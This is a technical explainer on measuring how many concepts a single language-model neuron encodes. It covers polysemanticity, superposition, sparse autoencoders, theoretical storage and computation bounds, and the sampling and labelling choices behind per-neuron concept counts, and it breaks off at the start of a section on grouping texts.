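# Neuron idea density: measuring how many concepts a single neuron encodes in language models

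## What it means for a neuron to encode several concepts

A neuron in a language model is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated properties of the text. This makes interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, much harder than it would be if each neuron corresponded to one recognisable property. Researchers analysing such a model need some idea of how many properties its neurons respond to. The literature has no established metric called "idea density" for this purpose, but it has several counts, some per neuron and some per layer, which can give quite different answers for the same model.

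Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token that its layers update in turn. An MLP layer takes the vector h for a token and computes

a = σ(W₁h + b₁)

where W₁ is a matrix of learned weights, b₁ a vector of learned offsets and σ a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry j of a is the activation of neuron j on that token. A second matrix then turns the activations into an update to the token's vector. A neuron therefore has a single number per token, and whatever it contributes to the computation has to pass through that number.

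### Polysemantic neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. An observer cannot tell from a high activation of this neuron which of the four is present. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

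The four kinds of text may share a property that people have overlooked. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, explains how to check this for a well-known neuron in an image model, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the neuron tracked a shared property such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. Researchers have run experiments of this sort and found that only cats and cars do.

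*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread in large language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) cites an earlier attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons using GPT-4. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) received a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. The other neurons are not necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron can also lack such an explanation because it follows no describable pattern or because GPT-4 explained it poorly.

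A model's computation is harder to trace when its neurons encode several concepts. AISafety.info gives the example of two neurons that encode five features each and are connected by one weight. That weight governs 25 connections between features, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

Any count also depends on what is being counted. For counting, a useful definition of a concept is a property of the text that a person or a labelling model can name, such as "French" or "dates". A feature is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Researchers usually assume that the model represents a feature as a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the activations of a layer's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines both terms differently. Its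 concepts need not have a human description, and its features may be any geometric structure that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

A researcher can count several concepts where a model has only one feature. In a hypothetical example from a comment under Chan's post, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examines a direction that tracks the estimated entropy of a physical system. The activation rises when the system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two gases mix. The researcher counts these as two concepts and concludes that the direction must be polysemantic, although both reflect the single feature of entropy.

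Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition for polysemanticity than most descriptions do. The neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations must change the model's behaviour with respect to both. Counting concepts from activations alone does not test the second requirement.

### Superposition, and polysemanticity without it

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer of N neurons has room for only N exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, whose overlap does little harm as long as few features are active on the same token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrates the effect in small artificial networks. A second neuron in the model Bricken and colleagues studied responds to a mixture of non-English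 languages, which they consider sensible because languages rarely occur together and so rarely interfere with each other.

If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. The converse does not hold, and this is Chan's main point. Take two features with strengths f and g, and two neurons. If neuron 1 carries f and neuron 2 carries g, both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the features by 45 degrees against the neurons:

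a₁ = (f + g)/√2  and  a₂ = (f − g)/√2

Each neuron now responds to both features, and someone who inspects either neuron will call it polysemantic. But the layer has only as many features as neurons, and reversing the rotation recovers both features exactly; for example, f = (a₁ + a₂)/√2. No such rotation exists under superposition, where features outnumber neurons, because a space of N dimensions can have at most N mutually perpendicular axes.

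*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats polysemanticity as a consequence of the freedom to choose a different set of coordinates. That seems too strong for MLP neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations changes what the layer computes. In the example above, ReLU would set a₂ to zero whenever g is larger than f. Researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis for this reason. The argument fits the residual stream (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) much better because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out one set of axes.

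Why, then, would features in an MLP layer fail to line up with its neurons? Chan considers it likely that training often stops at a good solution that is not the best one and that happens to mix unrelated features. If two features rarely occur together, training has little incentive to pull them apart. Features that correlate strongly in the data may also end up on one neuron. And sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. Chan's example is multiplication, which a network with one ReLU layer can approximate through the identity

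xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

If a model's neurons respond to x + y and x − y, an observer who varies x and y one at a time finds neurons that fire for both. Chan has some sympathy for the view that x + y and x − y are the real features and that the observer looked for the wrong ones. However, he does not think that correlation or this kind of mixing explains the blatant cases in language models, where the concepts are almost certainly unrelated.

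While trying to design models without superposition, Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that a text always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token, and that the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

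Chan expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, and he says he has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Finding five concepts on a neuron therefore does not show that the layer has five times as many features as neurons, or even that it has more features than neurons.

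### Sparse autoencoders

To count features one first has to find them, and the standard tool for that is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector a and computes

z = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b_d) + bₑ)

The vector z usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Each entry is a latent, and on any given token almost all of them should be zero, which is why z is called a sparse code. The decoder then computes the reconstruction

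â = W_d z + b_d

so that, apart from a constant offset, the rebuilt activation is a sum of a few columns of W_d, each multiplied by the value of its latent. These columns are the directions that the SAE proposes as features. Training minimises, on average over a very large number of tokens,

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent values, which discourages using many latents at once, and λ sets how heavily training weighs sparsity against accuracy. Developers typically fix the columns of W_d at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making z small and W_d large, without making the code any sparser. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

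Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this type on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512 neurons. The one they analysed most closely had 4,096 latents. One latent fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. Inspecting the neurons would have missed it, because Arabic appeared only once across all the neurons' lists of their 20 most activating texts. The latent's direction was also spread across neurons. When scaled to length one, it had a coefficient of at least 0.1 for 27 of the 512 neurons.

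A latent may or may not match a feature of the model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the same work for general readers, describes a layer of 512 neurons decomposed into more than 4,000 features. That count comes from the researchers' decision to use 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron. They also trained SAEs with as few as 512 latents and as many as 131,072, and larger SAEs tend to replace one latent with several narrower ones. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

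### What there is to count

At least four quantities appear in discussions of how much a neuron encodes:

- Concepts per neuron is the number of distinct concepts to which one given neuron responds. For the neuron with the citations and the Korean text it is four, or more if the description leaves something out.
- Features per neuron, or F/N, is the number of features in a layer divided by its number of neurons. It describes the layer, and no individual neuron has an F/N.
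- Neurons per feature is the number of neurons over which one feature extends. For the Arabic latent it is 27, if one ignores coefficients below 0.1.
- Activation density is the share of tokens on which a neuron or a latent is active.

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a neuron is active, so unlike the other measures, it does not count concepts. A neuron that encodes three concepts, such as Hebrew, DNA sequences and chess notation, may be active on far fewer tokens than a neuron that encodes only commas, which fires on a few per cent of all tokens.

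The other three quantities depend on each other. Draw a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each neuron, and put a mark wherever a neuron takes part in a feature. Row by row, the number of marks is F times the mean number of neurons per feature. Column by column, it is N times the mean number of features on a neuron. The marks are the same, so if each feature corresponds to one concept,

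mean concepts per neuron = F × (mean neurons per feature) / N

Here is a layer with 8 features and 4 neurons, in which each feature uses 2 neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | × | × | | |
| Feature 2 | | | × | × |
| Feature 3 | × | | × | |
| Feature 4 | | × | | × |
| Feature 5 | × | | | × |
| Feature 6 | | × | × | |
| Feature 7 | × | × | | |
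| Feature 8 | | | × | × |
| Features on the neuron | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Dividing features by neurons gives F/N = 8/4 = 2, but inspecting the neurons shows 8 × 2 / 4 = 4 features on each, because each feature uses two neurons. Both counts are correct. (Features 1 and 7 use the same two neurons, but in different proportions, so their directions differ.) Since every feature needs at least one neuron, F/N can never exceed the mean number of features per neuron, and the two are equal only if each feature uses only one neuron. In the rotated pair above, F/N is 1 and each neuron carries 2 features.

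The identity gives only the average number of features per neuron. The same 16 marks could be distributed so that one neuron takes part in all 8 features and the others in 3, 3 and 2. The identity also needs a cut-off for which coefficients to count, because the coefficients of a real feature are seldom exactly zero. In a comment published with the work of Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda described replicating it on another one-layer model. He found that 4% of the latents were each explained well by a single neuron and another 4% by 2 to 10 neurons. The remaining 92% were dense, with weight on many neurons. If all 4,096 latents in the original study extended over 27 neurons, as the Arabic one does, the average neuron would take part in 8 × 27 = 216 of them. This isn't a reliable estimate, because it rests on one hand-picked latent, but it shows that counting small contributions can give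 a much higher number than the few concepts a person would notice in a neuron's texts.

Published figures differ partly because they measure different things. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class in a labelled dataset, and reports an overlap of more than 60% for GPT-2 on IMDB, a collection of film reviews with two classes. Two random selections of 30% would overlap by about 30%, and both classes consist of film reviews, so the result is weak evidence that neurons encode unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) sorts the examples that represent a neuron's concept into two clusters and scores the neuron by how much the clusters differ in meaning, so a neuron with two concepts and a neuron with twenty can score the same.

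Studies that count concepts per neuron may disagree about when two concepts are distinct. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to a dataset that includes words with several meanings. In about 57% of the pairs of these inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, the two inputs shared a word form and did not involve different concepts. A neuron that fires on "bank" both in a sentence about a river and in one about loans encodes two concepts if we count by meaning, but only one if we count by spelling.

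## How many features per neuron to expect from theory

Researchers cannot check a count of features in a language model because nobody knows which features the model represents. In a small artificial network, they choose the features themselves and can read from the weights how many share a neuron. Mathematical results also give limits on how much sharing is possible in larger layers.

### The toy model of superposition

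*Toy Models of Superposition* uses artificial inputs made up of independent features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, with one column per feature and one row per hidden unit, compresses the list of values x into a shorter vector h, from which the network has to recover x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The hidden units stand for a layer's neurons, although the ReLU acts on the output and not on them.

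Without the ReLU, training keeps only the most important features, as many as there are hidden units. In a network with 20 features and 5 hidden units, adding the ReLU made no difference when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the network with the ReLU represented more than five of them, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through the smallest case, with two features and one neuron. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network can store the first feature and always output zero for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and the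 network outputs zero for both, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below ½, or below ⅓ if the network can output the dropped feature's average instead of zero.

Larger networks behave similarly. When a single feature is active, the ReLU removes every negative reading of an inactive feature, and a negative bias b can remove small positive ones. Most of the harm from interference occurs when several features are active together, which becomes rare as S approaches 1.

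In another experiment, with 400 equally important features and N = 30 hidden units, the researchers measured the average number of dimensions per feature as

D* = N / ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights. This sum is roughly the number of features that the network represents, because the column of a represented feature has a length of about 1 and the column of a dropped feature a length of about 0. D* is therefore approximately the inverse of F/N, if F counts only represented features. Over a wide range of sparsity D* stayed at ½, or two features per neuron, with the features arranged in opposite pairs.

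For one feature, the number of dimensions is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator how much all features together overlap with its direction. A feature that overlaps with no other has Dᵢ = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and a dropped feature has 0.

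In trained networks, the values of Dᵢ clustered at ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement of directions, such as a tetrahedron (¾) or a triangle (⅔). A layer built entirely from one of these arrangements would have between 1.3 and 2.7 features per neuron. The paper warns that this geometry may well be partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

### Five features in two neurons

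With two hidden units and five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, the network arranges the five feature directions as a regular pentagon. The table gives the weights for directions of length one, with feature 1 placed along neuron 1.

| | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Squared overlap with feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
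| Feature 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.65 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.10 |
| | 5 non-zero weights | 4 non-zero weights | Sum: 2.5 |

Feature 1 gets 1/2.5 = ⅖ of a dimension, and by symmetry so does every other feature. The five shares add up to the two available dimensions, and F/N is 2.5. But neuron 1 takes part in five features and neuron 2 in four, an average of 4.5 features per neuron.

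The count per neuron also depends on the pentagon's orientation. After a rotation by 10 degrees, both neurons have five non-zero weights, while F/N is still 2.5. The toy model does not favour any orientation, because its hidden units have no activation function. With a cut-off of 0.5, the weights in the table give three features on neuron 1 and four on neuron 2.

F/N can change abruptly with the data. When the researchers made one of the five features sufficiently rare, the network stopped representing it, and the pentagon gave way to two pairs of features, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. F/N fell from 2.5 to 2, although the number of features in the data and the number of neurons stayed the same.

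### Dividing capacity among features

Why does one feature get a dimension to itself while another gets a share or nothing at all? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a problem of dividing a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

and set it to zero if Wᵢ is zero. Capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of neurons. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is the same quantity as Dᵢ: multiplying the numerator and denominator of Dᵢ by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ.

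A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature gets a little more capacity. If two features that share dimensions had different marginal benefits, moving capacity to the one with the higher benefit would lower the loss. At the optimum, all features with partial capacity therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above λ when its capacity reaches 1, and no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ even at zero capacity.

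Sharing only occurs if each additional bit of capacity is worth less than the one before. Otherwise it pays to complete one feature before starting on the next. Scherlis and colleagues calculate where the boundary lies in a model whose neurons square their inputs and whose task is to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The answer depends on the kurtosis κ of the features, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. If κ is 3 or less, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. If κ is above 3, the optimal capacity is

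Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. In this formula λ is a constant that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons.

If each feature is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, its kurtosis κ is 1/p. Features start to share dimensions when κ exceeds 3, which here means that each feature is active on less than a third of inputs. At p = 1%, κ is 100. Features with importance above λ then get a whole dimension each, and features with importance below 2λ/99 get none. Those in between, which span a roughly fifty-fold range of importance, share dimensions.

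Suppose a layer with 3 neurons represents 6 very sparse features. If all six are equally important, each gets half a dimension. If one becomes at least 2.5 times as important as the others, it gets its own dimension and the other five get ⅖ of a dimension each. The average number of features per neuron (F/N) is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether any feature has a dimension to itself.

A feature that gets a whole dimension does not necessarily get a whole neuron, because rotating W leaves every capacity unchanged. The exact thresholds are specific to the quadratic model, although Scherlis and colleagues found that the same diagram predicted reasonably well how trained networks with other activation functions behaved. Applying the formula to a language model would require W, which nobody has.

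### Sharing that starts by chance

Features share neurons in these models because there are too few for each feature to have its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues also produced polysemantic neurons in a variant of the toy model that had at least as many neurons as features. They activated only one feature per input and added a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations.

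Each of the feature's weights grows in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the others vanish, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron on which the feature had its largest weight at random initialisation. Two given features end up on the same neuron with probability 1/N. There are about F²/2 pairs of features, so we should expect about F²/(2N) collisions.

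In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron stops encoding at least one of them. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the ReLU at the output removes the interference and training does not push the features apart. This leaves about F²/(4N) neurons with two features each. In the experiments, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this trend and roughly matched the predicted constant.

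With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives about 250 polysemantic neurons. With 10,000 neurons it still gives 25, although F/N is only 0.1. The expected number falls to one only at about 250,000 neurons. Giving a layer as many neurons as features would therefore not eliminate this kind of polysemanticity.

The experiment gives little guidance on how often this happens in language models. A neuron with its own ReLU cannot have a negative activation, so it cannot represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones. The report suggests that two features could still share a neuron if they never occur in the same context. A reader objected that the result probably depends on never activating two features together, and predicted far fewer polysemantic neurons if features occurred independently. The reply was that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice,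 but that this needs testing. Developers also seldom penalise activations in this way, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

Initialization can also reduce how many features share a neuron. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) started training with a negative bias on the neurons. Many of them became monosemantic, even when there were fewer neurons than features, and the loss was no worse.

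### How many features a layer can store

Capacity places no upper limit on F/N, because any number of features can each have a tiny share of it. F/N is limited only if the features must be recoverable from the activations. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) assume that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, and that at most k features are active on any input. They ask how many neurons are needed to recover every feature's value to within ε for every such input.

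The number of features a neuron can encode depends on how the features are read from the activations. For non-linear methods, there is a long-established result from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs signals from few measurements. The method considers all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If k of the F features are active and the feature directions are suitable, this recovers the features exactly, and on the order of k log(F/k) neurons are enough.

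A linear method is much simpler. For each feature, it multiplies the activations by a fixed readout vector and adds up the results. Every other active feature can add a small error to this sum, and in the worst case k such errors have the same sign. To keep their total below ε, each must stay below ε/k. Random directions in a layer of N neurons have overlaps this small for all pairs of features if N is on the order of k² log F / ε².

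Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions and readouts does much better. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. This creates so many interfering pairs that at least one feature has 2k others interfering with it. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and an input that activates those k makes the feature's readout wrong. The resulting lower bound on the layer's width is of order (k²/log k) log(F/k).

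The table shows the values of these expressions for 100,000 features, with at most 20 active at once. The figures omit all constant factors, including the dependence on ε.

| Method of reading | Expression | Neurons | F/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, enough neurons | k ln(F/k) | 170 | 590 |
| Linear, lower bound | (k²/ln k) ln(F/k) | 1,140 | 88 |
| Linear, enough neurons | k² ln F | 4,600 | 22 |

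The missing constants can greatly change the estimate. Following the proof for random directions gives N = 4k² ln F / ε². An error of ε = 0.5 is about the largest at which one can still tell a feature with value 1 from one with value 0. At that error, the formula gives about 74,000 neurons, so F/N is only 1.4. However, this number of neurons guarantees the error bound for every possible combination of 20 features. On a typical input, the disturbances largely cancel. For random directions and 20 features active at full strength, the error has a standard deviation of about √(k/N), which is 0.07 with 4,600 neurons.

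The result is also sensitive to k. If 40 features can be active at once instead of 20, the neuron count in the last row of the table rises to about 18,400 and F/N drops to 5.4. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

For a language model, the linear rows are probably more relevant than the non-linear one. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies an activation function. For features that are either on or off, and for k below √F, Garg and colleagues show that a bias and an increasing activation function do not change the order of the lower bound. The encoder of a ReLU autoencoder has the same form, so the same limit applies if it must detect every feature correctly on every input, whatever its dictionary size.

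### Computing with shared neurons

A model also has to compute new features from the stored ones. For example, a "French date" feature could be the logical AND of "French" and "date", active only when both are. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them.

Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of F pairwise ANDs, with only its parameters changing from list to list. Specifying a list takes on the order of F log F bits. A network with a fixed number of layers has on the order of N² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N must be at least on the order of √(F log F). Equivalently, N neurons can compute at most on the order of N²/log N features, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially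 with N.

For 100,000 output features, √(F ln F) is about 1,070 neurons, or 93 features per neuron. Adler and Shavit's construction uses on the order of √F log F neurons, which is about 3,640, or 27 features per neuron. These figures again omit constants and assume that at most two input features are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes from the gap between storing and computing that models are probably under strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

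The lower bound does not apply to a single fixed task. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs. As Shi and colleagues explain, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs sometimes activate the same neurons, but this averages out when inputs are sparse.

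If every input has its own axis, a width on the order of (log n)⁸ is enough for n inputs and a fixed error. This grows much more slowly than the number of outputs, n(n − 1)/2. But for a million inputs, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion, so the formula can't be used to estimate the size of a real layer. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √n.

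Hänni and colleagues also show that suitable random networks allow a linear readout of all the ANDs without any training. Being able to read "French date" from a layer therefore doesn't show that the model computes it for any purpose. Counting every readable combination as a feature would greatly inflate F.

Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments on whether trained networks share neurons when they compute. The network had 50 neurons and had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 feature values x. In 2025 Braun and colleagues reported a lower loss than a network could reach by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the others. Bhagat and colleagues later found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and that it disappeared when they removed the mixing.

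Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task and found that the choice of loss alone determined whether neurons were shared. With the usual squared error, the network handled only half of the features. With the error raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100, although its outputs were on average about a fifth too small. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, even though F/N was only 2.

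### Applying the bounds to a real layer

For 100,000 features and k = 20, the storage results allow anywhere from about one to several hundred features per neuron, depending on the method of reading, the tolerated error and the constants. In a language model, F and k are also unknown, as is how accurately later layers need to read a feature. A trained model may also store fewer features than the bounds allow.

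The range is even wider for a single neuron. In the random construction of Garg and colleagues, every weight is +1/√N or −1/√N, so every neuron takes part in all 100,000 features. In the model with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, most neurons carry none and about 25 carry two. Theory permits both extremes, so estimating the number for a particular neuron in a language model requires observing that neuron.

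## Counting concepts in the texts that activate a neuron

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect texts that activate it strongly, sort them into groups by what they have in common, and count the groups. At first people read the texts, but later studies used language models for most of the reading. Choices at every step can raise or lower the count.

### Patterns that human readers found

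Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made an early count in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They studied a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million tokens. Each MLP layer has 4,096 neurons, and they picked ten at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each neuron they picked, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. (The sentence "I love dogs" has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.

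Graduate students in natural language processing read these prefixes, with one student assigned to each neuron. They had to describe every pattern that occurred in at least 3 of the 25 prefixes and classify it as shallow, such as a recurring phrase, or semantic, such as a recurring topic. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, and semantic patterns became more common in the layers above.

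The patterns may overlap, so the figure of 3.6 is not the number of unrelated concepts on a neuron. Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for one neuron. The student found two patterns in them, marking 21 prefixes as ending with the word "press" and 4 as related to news, including 3 marked as both. Someone who sorted the prefixes by meaning might have counted differently, since "press" refers to pushing a button in some of them, to journalists in others and to a wrestling move in one. The student did not mark a prefix about interviews with the gaming press as related to news. With only one reader per neuron, we can't tell how much the count depends on the reader.

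The students also read only 25 of the prefixes that activated each neuron. On a typical text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, so an average neuron must have been active on at least ten million prefixes of the training data.

### One description per neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the reading in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 some of the texts that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with the activation on each token, and had it write a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. In the scoring, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it in *Automated Interpretability*, a language model receives only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

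Bills and colleagues did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and Chan cites their attempt. According to OpenAI's summary, a little over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Polysemanticity could explain the low scores, but so could the quality of GPT-4's explanations. People still wrote better ones, and scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the activations on them.

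Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for these directions in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. One would expect this gap if neurons mix several concepts that other directions separate. However, the search selected directions for their high scores, so their scores don't show how easy a typical feature is to explain.

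A high score doesn't prove that a neuron has only one concept, either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took the explanations literally and checked whether each neuron fires on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. They found high error rates even for the explanations with the highest confidence. Whatever the score of a single description, it doesn't show how many concepts the description missed.

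### From a corpus to a count

Methods that allow for several concepts follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Choose a corpus.
2. Record the neuron's activations on it.
3. Sample texts that activate the neuron.
4. Group the sampled texts.
5. Label each group.
6. Count the groups that differ in meaning.

The corpus limits which concepts can turn up. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. In a corpus without Korean text, it would appear to have only three concepts. Finding rare concepts requires a large corpus. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 web texts. If a concept occurs in one text out of 100,000, a corpus of this size has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

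Researchers who record a neuron's activations have to decide how to rank texts of many tokens. They can use the highest activation on any token or the average over the whole text. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) uses the average, for texts of 512 tokens. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on a single word and 0 on the rest of such a text, the average is about 0.02. A text on which the neuron has an activation of 0.1 throughout ranks higher, although the neuron never responds strongly to it. Averaging therefore favours concepts that run through an entire text, such as a topic or a style, over concepts that consist of a single word.

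In newer models such as Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers who collect only the highest activations miss any concept that makes the neuron's activation negative.

How the texts are sampled probably affects the count more than any other choice made before grouping them. For example, in a corpus of one million texts, a neuron that encodes two concepts might have activations between 8 and 10 on 500 texts with chemical formulas, between 4 and 7 on 5,000 texts with football results, and below 4 on everything else. The table compares three ways of sampling.

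| Sampling rule | Chemical formulas | Football results | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 highest activations | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| The first 100 texts with at least 75% of the maximum | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 texts, evenly spaced by rank in the top 1% | 50 | 500 | 450 |

The rule in the first row, which Geva and colleagues used, gives a count of one. Foote chose the second rule over taking the 100 highest activations, to capture more behaviours below the maximum, but it also gives a count of one here because no football text reaches 75% of the maximum, which is 7.5. Sampling only the top texts tends to make the count too low. The third rule, from Kopf and colleagues, finds both concepts but also picks up 450 texts that activate the neuron only weakly. These texts may have nothing in common, but a clustering algorithm may still group them into what look like further concepts, so sampling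 a wide range can make the count too high.

A small sample of texts can also miss a neuron's rare behaviours. Foote shows a neuron in GPT-2 small with one common and one rare behaviour, and texts of the common kind outnumber the others almost 50 to 1. A random sample of 25 such texts has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the rare kind, and about a 1% chance of including three, the number that students in Geva's study would have needed to record a pattern. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 texts of the rare kind.

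Labelling can also make the count too low or too high. If a group has no common theme, a language model may list its contents instead. One label that Kopf and colleagues obtained for GPT-2 XL includes rope access, locations in Arkansas, probation terms and Nigerian aid, but it still counts as one label. A labelling model may also describe two similar groups in different words, which makes them appear to be two concepts.

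### Grouping texts by what the neuron responds to

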